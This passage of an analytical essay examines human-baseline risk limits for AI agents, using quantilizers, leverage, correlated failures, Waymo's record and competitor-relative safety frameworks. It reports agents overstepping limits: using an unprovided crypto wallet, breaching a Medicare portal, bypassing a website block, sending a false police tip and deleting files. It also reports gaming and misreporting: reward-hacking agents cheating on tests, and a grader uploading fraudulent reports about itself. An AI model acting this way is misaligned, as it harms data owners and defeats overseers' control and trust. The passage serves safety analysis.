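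In the insulin simulation, agents with a penalty on their actions did slightly worse than the base policy. The best agent with a penalty on states and actions together closed about 86% of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true goal. In a pandemic simulation, the best of these methods closed only about 21% of the gap. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that answers one question at a time, because there is only one step, but not for an agent that works through hundreds of steps.

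Their penalty is weaker than Kosoy's because it limits the average ratio between the agent's visits and the baseline's, whereas Kosoy's limits the largest ratio. Suppose the baseline spends a trillionth of its time in a disastrous state. If the largest ratio is 100, the agent spends at most one ten-billionth of its time there. If only the average ratio is 100, it can spend up to one 100,000th of its time there, which is 10 million times the baseline's share. That state would use up the whole permitted average, but its ratio can be this large because the average weights each state by how often the agent is in it, and the agent is rarely in this one. An average may be good enough for traffic jams and glucose levels, but it could allow a large increase in the rare events that a limit on catastrophe is supposed to prevent.

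Like quantilizing over whole plans, limiting visits to unfamiliar states can block improvements. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a test in four small grid-world games, with ten runs of each. In every game, one agent followed a safe policy, one maximized a flawed score and one maximized the true score. In many cases, no penalty on unfamiliar states, whatever its strength, ranked the true-score agent above both of the others. A penalty strong enough to reject the flawed-score agent also rejected the true-score agent, presumably because both had moved away from what the safe agent did.

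### A multiple for the whole year

Supporters of relative standards can reply that the rule should cover the whole fleet for a whole year. The fleet's yearly risk could then be at most 100 times the yearly risk of some group of humans, and adding copies would not automatically raise the limit. A chain of ten steps would also count as one outcome, so the limit would apply to the chain's total risk after the factors for each step are multiplied together.

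The reply is correct, but a great deal depends on which humans are in the group. With the invented figures from the earlier example, each worker has a one in 100 billion chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and the fleet has 10,000 copies:

| Human baseline | Its risk per year | Limit for the fleet at *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in a billion |
| One worker per copy | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
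| Enough workers to make as many decisions | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| The whole workforce | 1% | none |

The third baseline gives the same 1% as the rule for single decisions, and the limit would again rise with every copy the developer added. Under the second, the limit also rises with the number of copies, although it accounts for their speed. Only a group of fixed size removes the effect of volume. The rule is then nearly an absolute standard, since it caps the total risk at a fixed level, but nobody knows that level unless they know the group's own risk.

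Someone also has to count every copy of the agent, including those that customers run on their own computers. A single copy can't work out the total from its own behaviour. Because decisions can build on one another, the human's yearly risk can't be calculated just by multiplying the average risk per decision by the number of decisions. To learn what people do over a whole year, a developer would need records of whole years. A thousand employees who make 10 million decisions in a year provide only a thousand examples of a working year.

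Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, show how to work backwards from a tolerated level of risk to a permitted ratio. Their method starts with a policy known to be safe, records of what happened when an agent followed it, and the level of risk the user accepts. It then calculates how far the probabilities of a new, more ambitious policy may rise above those of the safe one. When the new policy runs, the software rejects some of its proposals to keep it within that ratio. The researchers applied the method to tasks where errors are common enough to count, including answering medical questions and designing biological molecules.

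The method would be hard to use for catastrophes. Its tolerance applies to each action, so the user would have to divide a yearly limit by the number of actions in a year. For the fleet of 10,000 copies, a limit of one in 100,000 per year becomes 10^-16 per decision. The method also allows for the next, untested action going as badly as it can. Even if no recorded decision had ended in disaster, it would therefore need roughly 10^16 of them, which would take the billion workers 1,000 years to make.

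A quantilizer could meet a yearly multiple without these records of harm, but it would have to treat all of the fleet's 10^11 decisions as one plan and choose from the best tenth of the plans an equally busy human workforce might carry out. If each decision is independent and has the plant's cost-cutting options, this would raise the average saving per decision by only about seven cents above the human average of $25,000. Designers could do much better by restricting only the few dangerous decisions, but they would need to know which ones those were, and quantilizers appealed to them because they don't require that knowledge.

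## Is the same action as safe when an AI agent takes it?

The quantilizer's guarantee assumes that an action is equally harmful whoever takes it. In practice, the harm can depend on who acts. If a manager switches off one plant's leak shutdown system by mistake, someone on the next shift will probably notice before any gas escapes, but an agent that runs 40 plants could switch off all 40 systems within a second.

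To allow for this, let h(a) be the probability that action a leads to a catastrophe when a human takes it, and g(a) the probability when the agent takes it. The agent still takes each action at most *k* times as often as the human, so its risk per decision is at most:

k × Σ D(a) g(a)

The sum is the risk that the agent would pose if it behaved exactly like the human. Leverage is the ratio of that sum to the human's own risk:

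L = Σ D(a) g(a) / Σ D(a) h(a)

The lower sum is *p*, so the agent's risk per decision is at most *k* × *p* × *L*. Over a year, the fleet's limit becomes:

P(at least one catastrophe in the year) ≤ k × p × L × N

In the earlier example of a billion workers and 10,000 copies, the limit was 1% a year. With a leverage of ten, it is 10%, and a fleet running at that limit would probably cause a catastrophe within seven years instead of 69. With a leverage of 100, the rule sets no limit. In each case, the agent still takes every action at most 100 times as often as a person would.

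We can easily underestimate *L* if we look only at actions that are already dangerous when humans take them. Suppose workers take some routine action once in 1,000 decisions, and it is harmless when they do. If it has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe when the agent takes it, this action alone adds one in 10^12 to the upper sum. The human's risk in the example is one in 10^15, so the leverage is about 1,000. Limiting leverage therefore still requires a list of dangers, including ordinary actions that are dangerous only when an agent takes them.

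Leverage can also be below one. An agent that only drafts letters for a person to sign has less effect than the person does. Software can also block an agent outright from running certain commands, which is hard to do with an employee.

### Access to systems and money

The same action does more damage when whoever takes it has access to more. If a trainee deletes every file he can open, a department loses a folder, but the company may lose everything if an AI agent with the passwords to every server does the same.

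Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, which assesses the company's own model Claude Opus 4.6, is largely about this kind of access. AI models that write much of the critical code in a government or an AI company could insert security weaknesses or distort decisions. Anthropic notes that they might do so in pursuit of dangerous goals or through innocent mistakes when the stakes are high. It rates the overall risk from this model as very low but not negligible.

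Agents sometimes obtain access that nobody gave them. In June 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not provided and paid from it to complete a task. OpenAI discovered this in September, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Human contractors seldom pay from a stranger's wallet, so the case partly concerns how often an agent takes an action, which the multiple is supposed to limit. But an agent that controls more money than its designers planned for can also do more harm with its ordinary payments.

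### Too fast to stop, or too slow to notice

Many human mistakes do no lasting harm because somebody has time to undo them. *Gone in 9 Seconds* (2026), an article in the Australian computing magazine Information Age, describes a coding agent that deleted a company's main database along with its backups. An employee could have given the same commands, and they would have run just as quickly. But a person usually takes minutes to find the right system and type the command, and may have second thoughts or ask a colleague. The fleet of 10,000 copies in the example makes more than 28,000 decisions in nine seconds.

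People can also take a long time to find out what an agent has done. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline:

| Date | Days after the breach | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent breaks in |
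| 12 August | 54 | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | 84 | The agency's security staff see the email |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Human hackers can also go unnoticed for months, so the 54-day delay doesn't prove that leverage is above one. In that time, a worker in the example would make about 1,500 decisions and one copy of the agent about 1.5 million, but the volume *N* already includes those decisions. A delay adds to leverage when later decisions build on the first one, for instance by using passwords that the agent found during the break-in.

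### Checks that work on people

Some checks stop people before they act. Most employees who would like to steal from their company don't, partly because they fear prison. The base distribution already reflects that fear, so if people rarely steal, a quantilizer will rarely steal either, even though no court can jail it.

Other checks work after the action, as when a colleague queries a strange order or the police arrest a poisoner after the first victim. These checks make an action less harmful when a human takes it, but the agent doesn't inherit them by copying human choices. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform tasks on random web pages. The police treated the tip as spam. A person who sent false tips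 would risk prosecution, and a conviction might stop them. Anthropic took more than two months to find and disclose the tip, and until it did, nobody knew that other copies of the model might need stopping.

Fatigue and doubt can stop people from acting on harmful ideas, but may not stop an agent that favours high scores. One agent Forlini describes downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. The site blocked it at first, but the model, which OpenAI called "highly persistent", found a way around the block. It questioned several times in its written reasoning whether this was ethical, but carried on. A quantilizer could do the same without breaking its guarantee. For example, if nine in ten people give up when a website blocks them, and giving up scores worst, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 never gives up.

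Anthropic puts a lot of weight on review by colleagues. It considers serious harm very unlikely if models can't reliably do complex technical work and people closely review their output. If models routinely did major technical work with very little oversight, as senior technical employees do, it would consider such harm "highly plausible". But developers increasingly use other AI models as reviewers. In the hospital case, the model that graded the agent's work did not consistently flag the break-in and marked some answers correct. In October, another of OpenAI's graders tried to upload fraudulent reports about its own findings.

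### Copies that share one flaw

Suppose 100 people each run a power station, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly shutting it down in a severe heat wave. The grid can cope with losing ten stations, but losing more would cause a long blackout that kills thousands of people. A company then replaces all 100 operators with copies of one agent, which has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes every copy shut its station down.

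| | 100 people who fail independently | 100 copies with a possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given station shuts down | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of shutdowns | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one shutdown | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of more than ten | about 1 in 160 million | 1% |

The shared flaw makes the copies fail together. It doesn't raise the average number of failures, and it makes a heat wave with no failures much more likely, but it also makes the deadly blackout 1.6 million times as likely. The multiple is one, because each copy is exactly as likely as a person to make the mistake, so the whole increase is leverage. One operator's mistake is nearly harmless because the 99 others are probably keeping their stations running, but when one copy makes the mistake, every other copy makes it at the same time.

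When a single failure was enough to cause a catastrophe, shared flaws made a catastrophe less likely in any given year. Here they make it more likely, because the grid relies on the other operators to recover when one fails. Shared flaws also weaken any other safeguard in which one copy takes over from another or checks its work.

The table exaggerates the contrast, because human operators share manuals and training, and copies that receive different information won't all fail at once. But even if only one in 1,000 of the copies' mistakes came from a shared flaw, and the rest were independent, the blackout would be about 1,600 times as likely as with people. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes reports in July 2026 from developers in various places that the model had deleted their files and databases without permission. A model's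 habit of deleting things is a problem for all its users, not just for one company, as an employee's would be.

### When one copy follows another

Copies that see each other's work can also make failures more common, which a shared flaw alone doesn't necessarily do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, counting each agent once per round it played. The agents got programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed them not to write code just to get past the test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

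Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code. When the record showed a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents permission and shows them a method that works.

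Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when they stayed silent.

For the fleet's limit, this mostly concerns how often an agent misbehaves, not how much harm each action does. A developer who tested copies one at a time would have measured a failure rate of 7%, but the rate in a team could be 13 times as high. The formula holds only if the developer measures the agent's behaviour under the conditions the fleet will work in.

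The results vary widely between models and tasks. The first 14 experiments used one OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. When the networks worked on a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions was a cheat. People also break rules more readily after seeing others get away with it, and Vaid tested no humans, so the study doesn't show whether agents are worse than a human team. Cheating on a programming test is also very different from doing something that could kill thousands of people.

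### What the incidents say about *p* and *L*

None of these incidents was a catastrophe. Companies lost data, and OpenAI's agents obtained information that they should not have had.

The incidents provide no information about *p*, a human's risk. To estimate *L*, we would need to compare what happens when people and agents take the same action, and the published cases have no human counterpart. They don't give a failure rate for agents either. OpenAI's review covered billions of test and training runs, but the 19 cases on its public page are only those it found and published. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, acknowledges in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report. Some of the agents were also internal versions without the usual safeguards, so they may have been more dangerous than the products customers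 use.

The cases suggest that an agent can do something it shouldn't without anyone noticing promptly. Most of OpenAI's 19 incidents took place in May or June, and the company did not discover or disclose them until months later.

### Which human is the right comparison?

Supporters of the guarantee can reasonably reply that if an agent has more power than an ordinary worker, designers can take the base distribution from people in equally powerful jobs. An agent that runs an electricity grid would then imitate grid controllers, whose mistakes already have large effects.

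This does restore the assumption that an action is equally dangerous whoever takes it, at least as far as access is concerned. It doesn't make the agent any safer. Suppose that the agent's access makes each action ten times as dangerous, and that a careful expert is a tenth as risky as an average person with the same access. With a multiple of 100 and the same fleet as before, the limits are:

| Human comparison | Human risk per decision | Remaining leverage | Yearly limit for the fleet |
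|---|---|---|---|
| Average worker | 1 in 10^15 | 10 | 10% |
| Average person with the agent's access | 1 in 10^14 | 1 | 10% |
| Careful expert with a worker's access | 1 in 10^16 | 10 | 1% |
| Careful expert with the agent's access | 1 in 10^15 | 1 | 1% |

Comparing the agent with a more powerful human moves the factor of ten from *L* to *p* and leaves the product unchanged. Only choosing a more careful human lowers the limit. If a regulator measured the agent's actual risk instead of how often it takes each action, comparing it with a more powerful human would loosen the rule. "At most 100 times as dangerous as a worker" would allow a risk of one in 10^13 per decision, while "at most 100 times as dangerous as a person with the same access", which is the more realistic comparison, would allow one in 10^12.

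Few people hold very powerful posts, so there are few records to learn from. If a country has 500 grid controllers who each make 10,000 decisions a year, a mistake they make once in a billion decisions will happen about once every 200 years.

An action's safety depends partly on the people around whoever takes it. An employer may vet its human controllers, limit their shifts and require a second person to sign off on a dangerous command. If an agent takes over the job without the second sign-off, an action that was safe when a controller took it may no longer be safe. Keeping the sign-off solves this, but the agent then has to wait for a human and loses much of its speed.

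No human has a job equivalent to the whole fleet's. The nearest comparison is probably someone with 10,000 workers who carry out orders at once and without question, and few people would want an agent to have 100 times that person's chance of causing a catastrophe. The other way to make the comparison fair is to reduce the agent's power to that of an ordinary worker, with narrow permissions, enforced delays and human colleagues who can overrule it. That could bring leverage close to one, but the agent would lose much of the speed and reach that make agents worth buying.

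## Is it enough to be safer than a human for the same amount of work?

Companies mostly buy agents to do work that people already do, and those people cause harm too. If an agent does the same job at a tenth of the risk, replacing the people lowers the total risk, and it would be strange to forbid this just because the agent works fast. Supporters of a human baseline can therefore argue that regulators should compare agents with people by the risk per unit of useful work, such as a journey or a finished experiment.

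The argument is sound under two conditions. The agent's risk per task must be lower than the human's, and the amount of work must not grow by more than the same factor. If the risk per task falls by a factor of *s* and the amount of work grows by a factor of *m*, then as long as the risks are small:

new yearly risk = old yearly risk × m / s

Suppose that laboratories run 10,000 experiments a year on dangerous viruses, and each has a one in 10 million chance of starting a pandemic. Agents then take over the work and cut the risk per experiment tenfold. (These figures are invented.)

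| | People | Agents, same amount of work | Agents, 100 times the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments per year | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Risk per experiment | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Risk of a pandemic per year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

In the last column, each experiment is ten times as safe as before, but a pandemic is ten times as likely. Such growth in the number of experiments is plausible when work becomes cheap. A laboratory that has to pay a scientist for a week's work will run only its most promising experiments, but if an agent can do the same work overnight for a few dollars, the laboratory may run less promising ones too.

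A million experiments run by people would carry a risk of about 10% a year, which is higher than the agents' risk, but nobody would have hired enough scientists to run them. That comparison is therefore a weak defence of the baseline. A better defence is that the extra experiments are useful. If they lead to 20 times as many vaccines, the risk per vaccine has halved, and people might reasonably accept a higher total risk in return. To decide, they would need to know the total, which they can't work out from the risk per experiment alone.

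The argument also requires a much stricter rule than "at most 100 times as dangerous as a human". A quantilizer's guarantee limits its risk to a multiple of the human's, but that multiple is never below one, so the guarantee can't show that the quantilizer is a safer substitute. A low risk per decision also doesn't ensure a low risk per task. If a person finishes a task in ten decisions, and an agent takes 200 steps that are each half as risky, the agent's risk per task is ten times the person's.

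### How the law compares new vehicles with old ones

Transport regulators have long used this kind of comparison. Under a principle called GAMAB, a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing one. A French decree of 2003 made this principle binding on urban guided transport such as metros, according to STRMTG, the government's safety service for such systems. STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025) applies the same principle to automated road transport. France's ecology ministry explains that the rule covers passengers, staff and third parties. Because the rule concerns overall safety, a new system can be worse in one respect if it is better in others.

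European railways use GAMAB only where they have a suitable system to compare with. Under a method adopted in 2009, engineers can assess a significant change by following codes of practice or by comparing the new system with an equivalent one. If they can do neither, they have to estimate the risk explicitly, according to Global Railway Review.

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles for self-driving vehicles with two aims:

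- Authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.
- Road safety in Great Britain will be better than it would be without them.

The second aim resembles what engineers call a positive risk balance, which means that a new technology prevents more harm than it adds. This aim could take account of growth in traffic, since safer cars might still cause more injuries in total if people travelled much more. But the relevant section of the Act, which is not yet in force, doesn't specify whether "road safety" means injuries per mile or per year.

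The government published its draft principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government considers "careful and competent" a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or tired. It decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Britain has no large driverless fleets, so there would be too little data to test whether cars met the target, and collision figures would arrive only after the government had authorised the cars.

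The draft instead lists ten principles, most of them about how a car should behave, such as obeying temporary restrictions at roadworks and responding safely to the emergency services. The department expects cars that behave like careful drivers to also make the roads safer, which is similar to the inference driving examiners already make about people.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo compared its crashes with those of human drivers over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026:

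| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counted the crashes it had reported to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, regardless of who was at fault. It calculated the human rates from police records and mileage in the same areas, leaving out freeways, and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. It also raised the human injury rate, because about 32% of injury crashes never reach police records. Without this adjustment, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

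The human rates still include drunk and tired drivers, so they describe the average driver rather than the careful and competent driver in British law. The analysis also doesn't adjust for the time of day, and it combines many versions of the software. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer, an automated vehicle researcher at MIT, who considers the constant changes to Waymo's cars a reason for caution about the figures.

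An independent study by IIHS, a US road safety institute, supports the main finding. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. After removing duplicate reports and incidents too minor for a person to report, it found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than with human drivers. It could not make the same comparison for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

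Miles are an imperfect measure of useful work because robotaxis drive some of them empty on the way to their next passenger. If 40% of Waymo's miles were empty (another invented figure), its cars would have about 70% fewer injury crashes per passenger-carrying mile than people who drive themselves everywhere.

Waymo also considers whether growth in traffic could cancel the benefit. It argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes. That threshold doesn't follow from its figures. Human drivers have 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile, so Waymo's cars would have to drive 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced. How much this would add to total traffic depends on how much human driving they replace:

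| Share of human driving that Waymo replaces | Growth in total driving at which injury crashes return to their old level |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 46% |
| 100% | 460% |

Waymo's conclusion is probably still right. People want to spend only a limited amount of time in cars, and a taxi service is unlikely to create more than five miles of travel for every mile it replaces. The amount of work that software agents do has no such natural limit, because developers can keep adding copies.

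### The freeway ban

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into active construction lanes near San Francisco. The software had failed to recognise the construction zones, or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The company's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers all 3,871 of its cars that could drive on freeways without a driver, and estimates that every one had the defect. All the cars had new software by 29 June.

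On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered another construction closure near San Francisco. The next day, one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions, and also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) quotes the company calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

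The ban is consistent with Waymo's good record, which covers only surface streets. Even a record that included freeways might not show the problem, because a fleet can have far fewer crashes on average and still be unusually dangerous in one situation. Safer driving at city junctions does little to protect a road worker behind the cones. All the freeway cars also shared the same defect, whereas a person who misreads the cones is only one driver.

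The British draft handles this better than a comparison of averages would. A car that enters a closed work zone breaks the principle on temporary restrictions, no matter how rarely the rest of the fleet crashes. Under another principle, cars should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to one group of road users.

Sataua reports that Reimer considers human drivers a reasonable starting point but thinks robotaxis need to be "magnitudes safer" if they are going to expand. One reason to agree is that total harm also depends on how much the robotaxis drive. A fleet that is 5.6 times as safe per mile as the drivers it replaces can drive up to 5.6 times as many miles without increasing total harm, and a fleet that is 100 times as safe can drive up to 100 times as many.

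### Does the argument work for catastrophes?

Crashes are frequent enough to count. Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, and human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. Even so, Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately, and catastrophes are far rarer than fatal crashes.

Developers have reason to doubt that an agent with 82% fewer minor accidents would also cause 82% fewer catastrophes. By Waymo's own figures, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. If the improvement varies this much between two ordinary kinds of crash, it could be quite different for catastrophes, and an agent could even cause more of them than a human would. For example, an agent that rarely spills a sample might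 still be more likely than a person to design a dangerous virus.

Regulators can also correct mistakes about cars after they appear. At least 13 Waymo cars had entered construction zones before the company decided on a recall, and three more did so before it was clear that the new software hadn't solved the problem. Learning this way was acceptable in California because nobody got hurt, and even a serious crash would have injured a limited number of people. Insurers could have compensated them out of other customers' premiums. An AI catastrophe might come without such warnings, and no insurer could pay for the deaths of millions of people. After human extinction, nobody would be left to compensate or to correct the mistake.

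But refusing a safer substitute can also lead to deaths. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo estimates that its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If cities had kept the cars off the roads until they were perfect, people would have driven many of those miles and had some of those crashes. The Department for Transport similarly argues against a standard above "careful and competent" because it expects that a higher one would delay the benefits.

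The argument can also apply to catastrophes when the human work is itself dangerous. In the virus example, people have a one in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year, and agents doing the same amount of work would have a one in 10,000 chance. Waiting ten years before letting the agents take over would add almost one percentage point to the chance of a pandemic. A regulator who rejected the agents because one in 10,000 is too high would leave people exposed to a risk ten times as large.

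Comparing an agent with humans is harder when the agent prevents ordinary deaths but adds a new risk of catastrophe. Suppose an AI system would save 8,000 lives a year by preventing accidents, but would also add a small yearly chance of human extinction. With about 8 billion people alive, a one in a million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths a year, which cancels the benefit. If the chance were one in 10 million, the system would prevent ten times as many deaths as it caused on average, but if it were one in 100,000, it would prevent only a tenth as many. People who also care about future generations would want a much lower risk. An accident record can provide evidence for the 8,000 lives saved, but the decision also depends on the total risk of extinction, which a comparison with human accidents doesn't measure.

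A yearly limit based on the risk from a fixed group of people would keep the total risk from rising above theirs as the amount of work grows. In the virus example, a limit equal to the human laboratories' yearly risk would let the agents run up to 100,000 experiments a year, ten times as many as people did. At that limit, the chance of a pandemic would stay at one in 1,000 a year, or about 10% over a century. Anyone who considers that too high would already have objected to the human laboratories, and a limit based on those laboratories can't bring the risk any lower.

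## What happens when the baseline is other AI systems?

AI developers often compare a new model with models that other companies have already released. Unlike a baseline of human laboratories, this baseline changes as companies release new models.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for misuse. If a new model could help someone make a dangerous virus, its developer can block such requests, but doing so costs money and frustrates honest biologists. If anyone can already download another company's model that gives the same help, a terrorist can use that one instead. The developer might conclude that the block hardly reduces the total risk, and remove it.

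This idea entered company policy gradually. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first safety framework, a document in which a company explains how it will test and control its most dangerous models. It allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, it extended this to any competitor that passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Other companies followed in 2025. By that October, Williams and colleagues found comparisons with competitors, explicit or implied, in at least six of the 13 published frameworks:

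| Developer | How other companies' models matter |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It may lower its required safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | It may lower its required safeguards if a competitor releases a highly capable model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It may adjust security if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
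| Meta | A model is in the highest risk class only if some catastrophic scenario would not occur without it |
| Microsoft | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Under Meta's rule, if two available models could each enable the same attack, neither reaches the highest class, because the attack would still be possible with the other. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law. A miner works in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner could argue that the miner would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable.

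Other industries rarely compare risks this way. Williams and colleagues point out that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones under the GAMAB principle, but their baseline is the state of the art, whereas an AI developer that compares itself with competitors can choose the least careful one as its baseline.

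### What a developer would have to show

Before weakening a safeguard on these grounds, a developer would need to establish three things, and Williams and colleagues explain how it could get each one wrong:

1. The competitor's model has passed the same danger threshold. The developer may have to rely on the competitor's own publications, which can be incomplete or exaggerated. Even testing one's own model is hard. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not yet tell whether the model needed them.
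2. The competitor's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders can't always detect them by using the model.
3. Weakening the developer's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. The developer has to decide how large an increase is meaningful, then work out which safeguards it could relax without exceeding it.

A company under commercial pressure will be tempted to overestimate its competitor's abilities and underestimate its competitor's safeguards. Both errors favour weaker protection.

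Even a company with perfect information could fail to show the last point, because whether it holds depends on the kind of harm. For it to hold for misuse, bad actors would have to know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. For instance, a terrorist might know only the most famous chatbot and first get help when its developer removes the block on such requests.

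The number of accidents depends on how many people use a model. A competitor's chatbot might have a million users and give some of them dangerous medical advice. If a company with 100 million users lowers its safeguards to match, as many as 101 million people are exposed to that risk. The larger company could still truthfully report that its model is no worse than one already on the market.

The comparison is weakest for AI systems that cause a catastrophe through their own actions. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second model with the same chance could nearly double the total risk. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might exchange code or make each other's behaviour worse. A terrorist who has one helpful model may gain little from another, but an agent that could cause a disaster by itself usually adds to the danger. The main exception is an agent that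 takes over work from a more dangerous one.

### OpenAI's clause and the EU's code

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has had a section on marginal risk since April 2025. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that area, on three conditions:

- The change must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
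- OpenAI must announce it publicly.
- OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support this.

The last condition is supposed to prevent a race to the bottom. It would work if companies knew exactly how safe each other's models were, because a company that followed it would never become the least careful one. But suppose two companies follow it, and each overestimates the other's risk by 20%. Each then raises its own risk to just below what it believes the other's is. After ten adjustments, the true risk is about six times as high as at the start, and each company believes it is the safer one.

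OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model the company rates "Critical" for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Two weeks earlier, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework, so the conditions may change.

Williams and colleagues read the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to comply with the AI Act, as apparently allowing a company to consider openly available models when it decides how well to secure its own. They find it unclear whether the same applies to safety measures. Treating the two differently makes some sense, because security measures mostly stop thieves from stealing a model, and theft matters less if an equally capable model is free to download. A safety measure may also have to stop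 the model itself from doing harm, which is just as necessary when a competitor's model is openly available.

### How small steps add up

Suppose that today's best model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and that a rule allows each new release to be up to 20% riskier than the one before. These figures are invented. The table compares this rule with a limit on the difference in risk between one release and the next, and with a limit that always uses today's model as the baseline.

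| Releases from now | At most 20% above the previous release | At most 0.02 percentage points above the previous release | At most 20% above today's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| 10 | 0.62% | 0.30% | 0.12% |
| 20 | 3.8% | 0.50% | 0.12% |

After ten releases under the first rule, the risk is about 6.2 times the original. The tenth release adds slightly more risk than today's model has in total, but a reviewer who compares it with the ninth sees the same 20% increase as at every earlier release. If the older models stay in use and their risks add up, the combined risk is about 3.2% a year, or 32 times the original. Limiting the difference in risk between releases, instead of the ratio, slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

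The growth in risk depends on the number of releases, not on how much time passes. A single company that releases one model a year would take ten years to reach 6.2 times the original risk. Five companies that each release two models a year could reach that level in one year if they compare each model with the latest on the market.

The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". It can happen without any company behaving recklessly, because each company in the sequence can correctly report that it added only a little risk.

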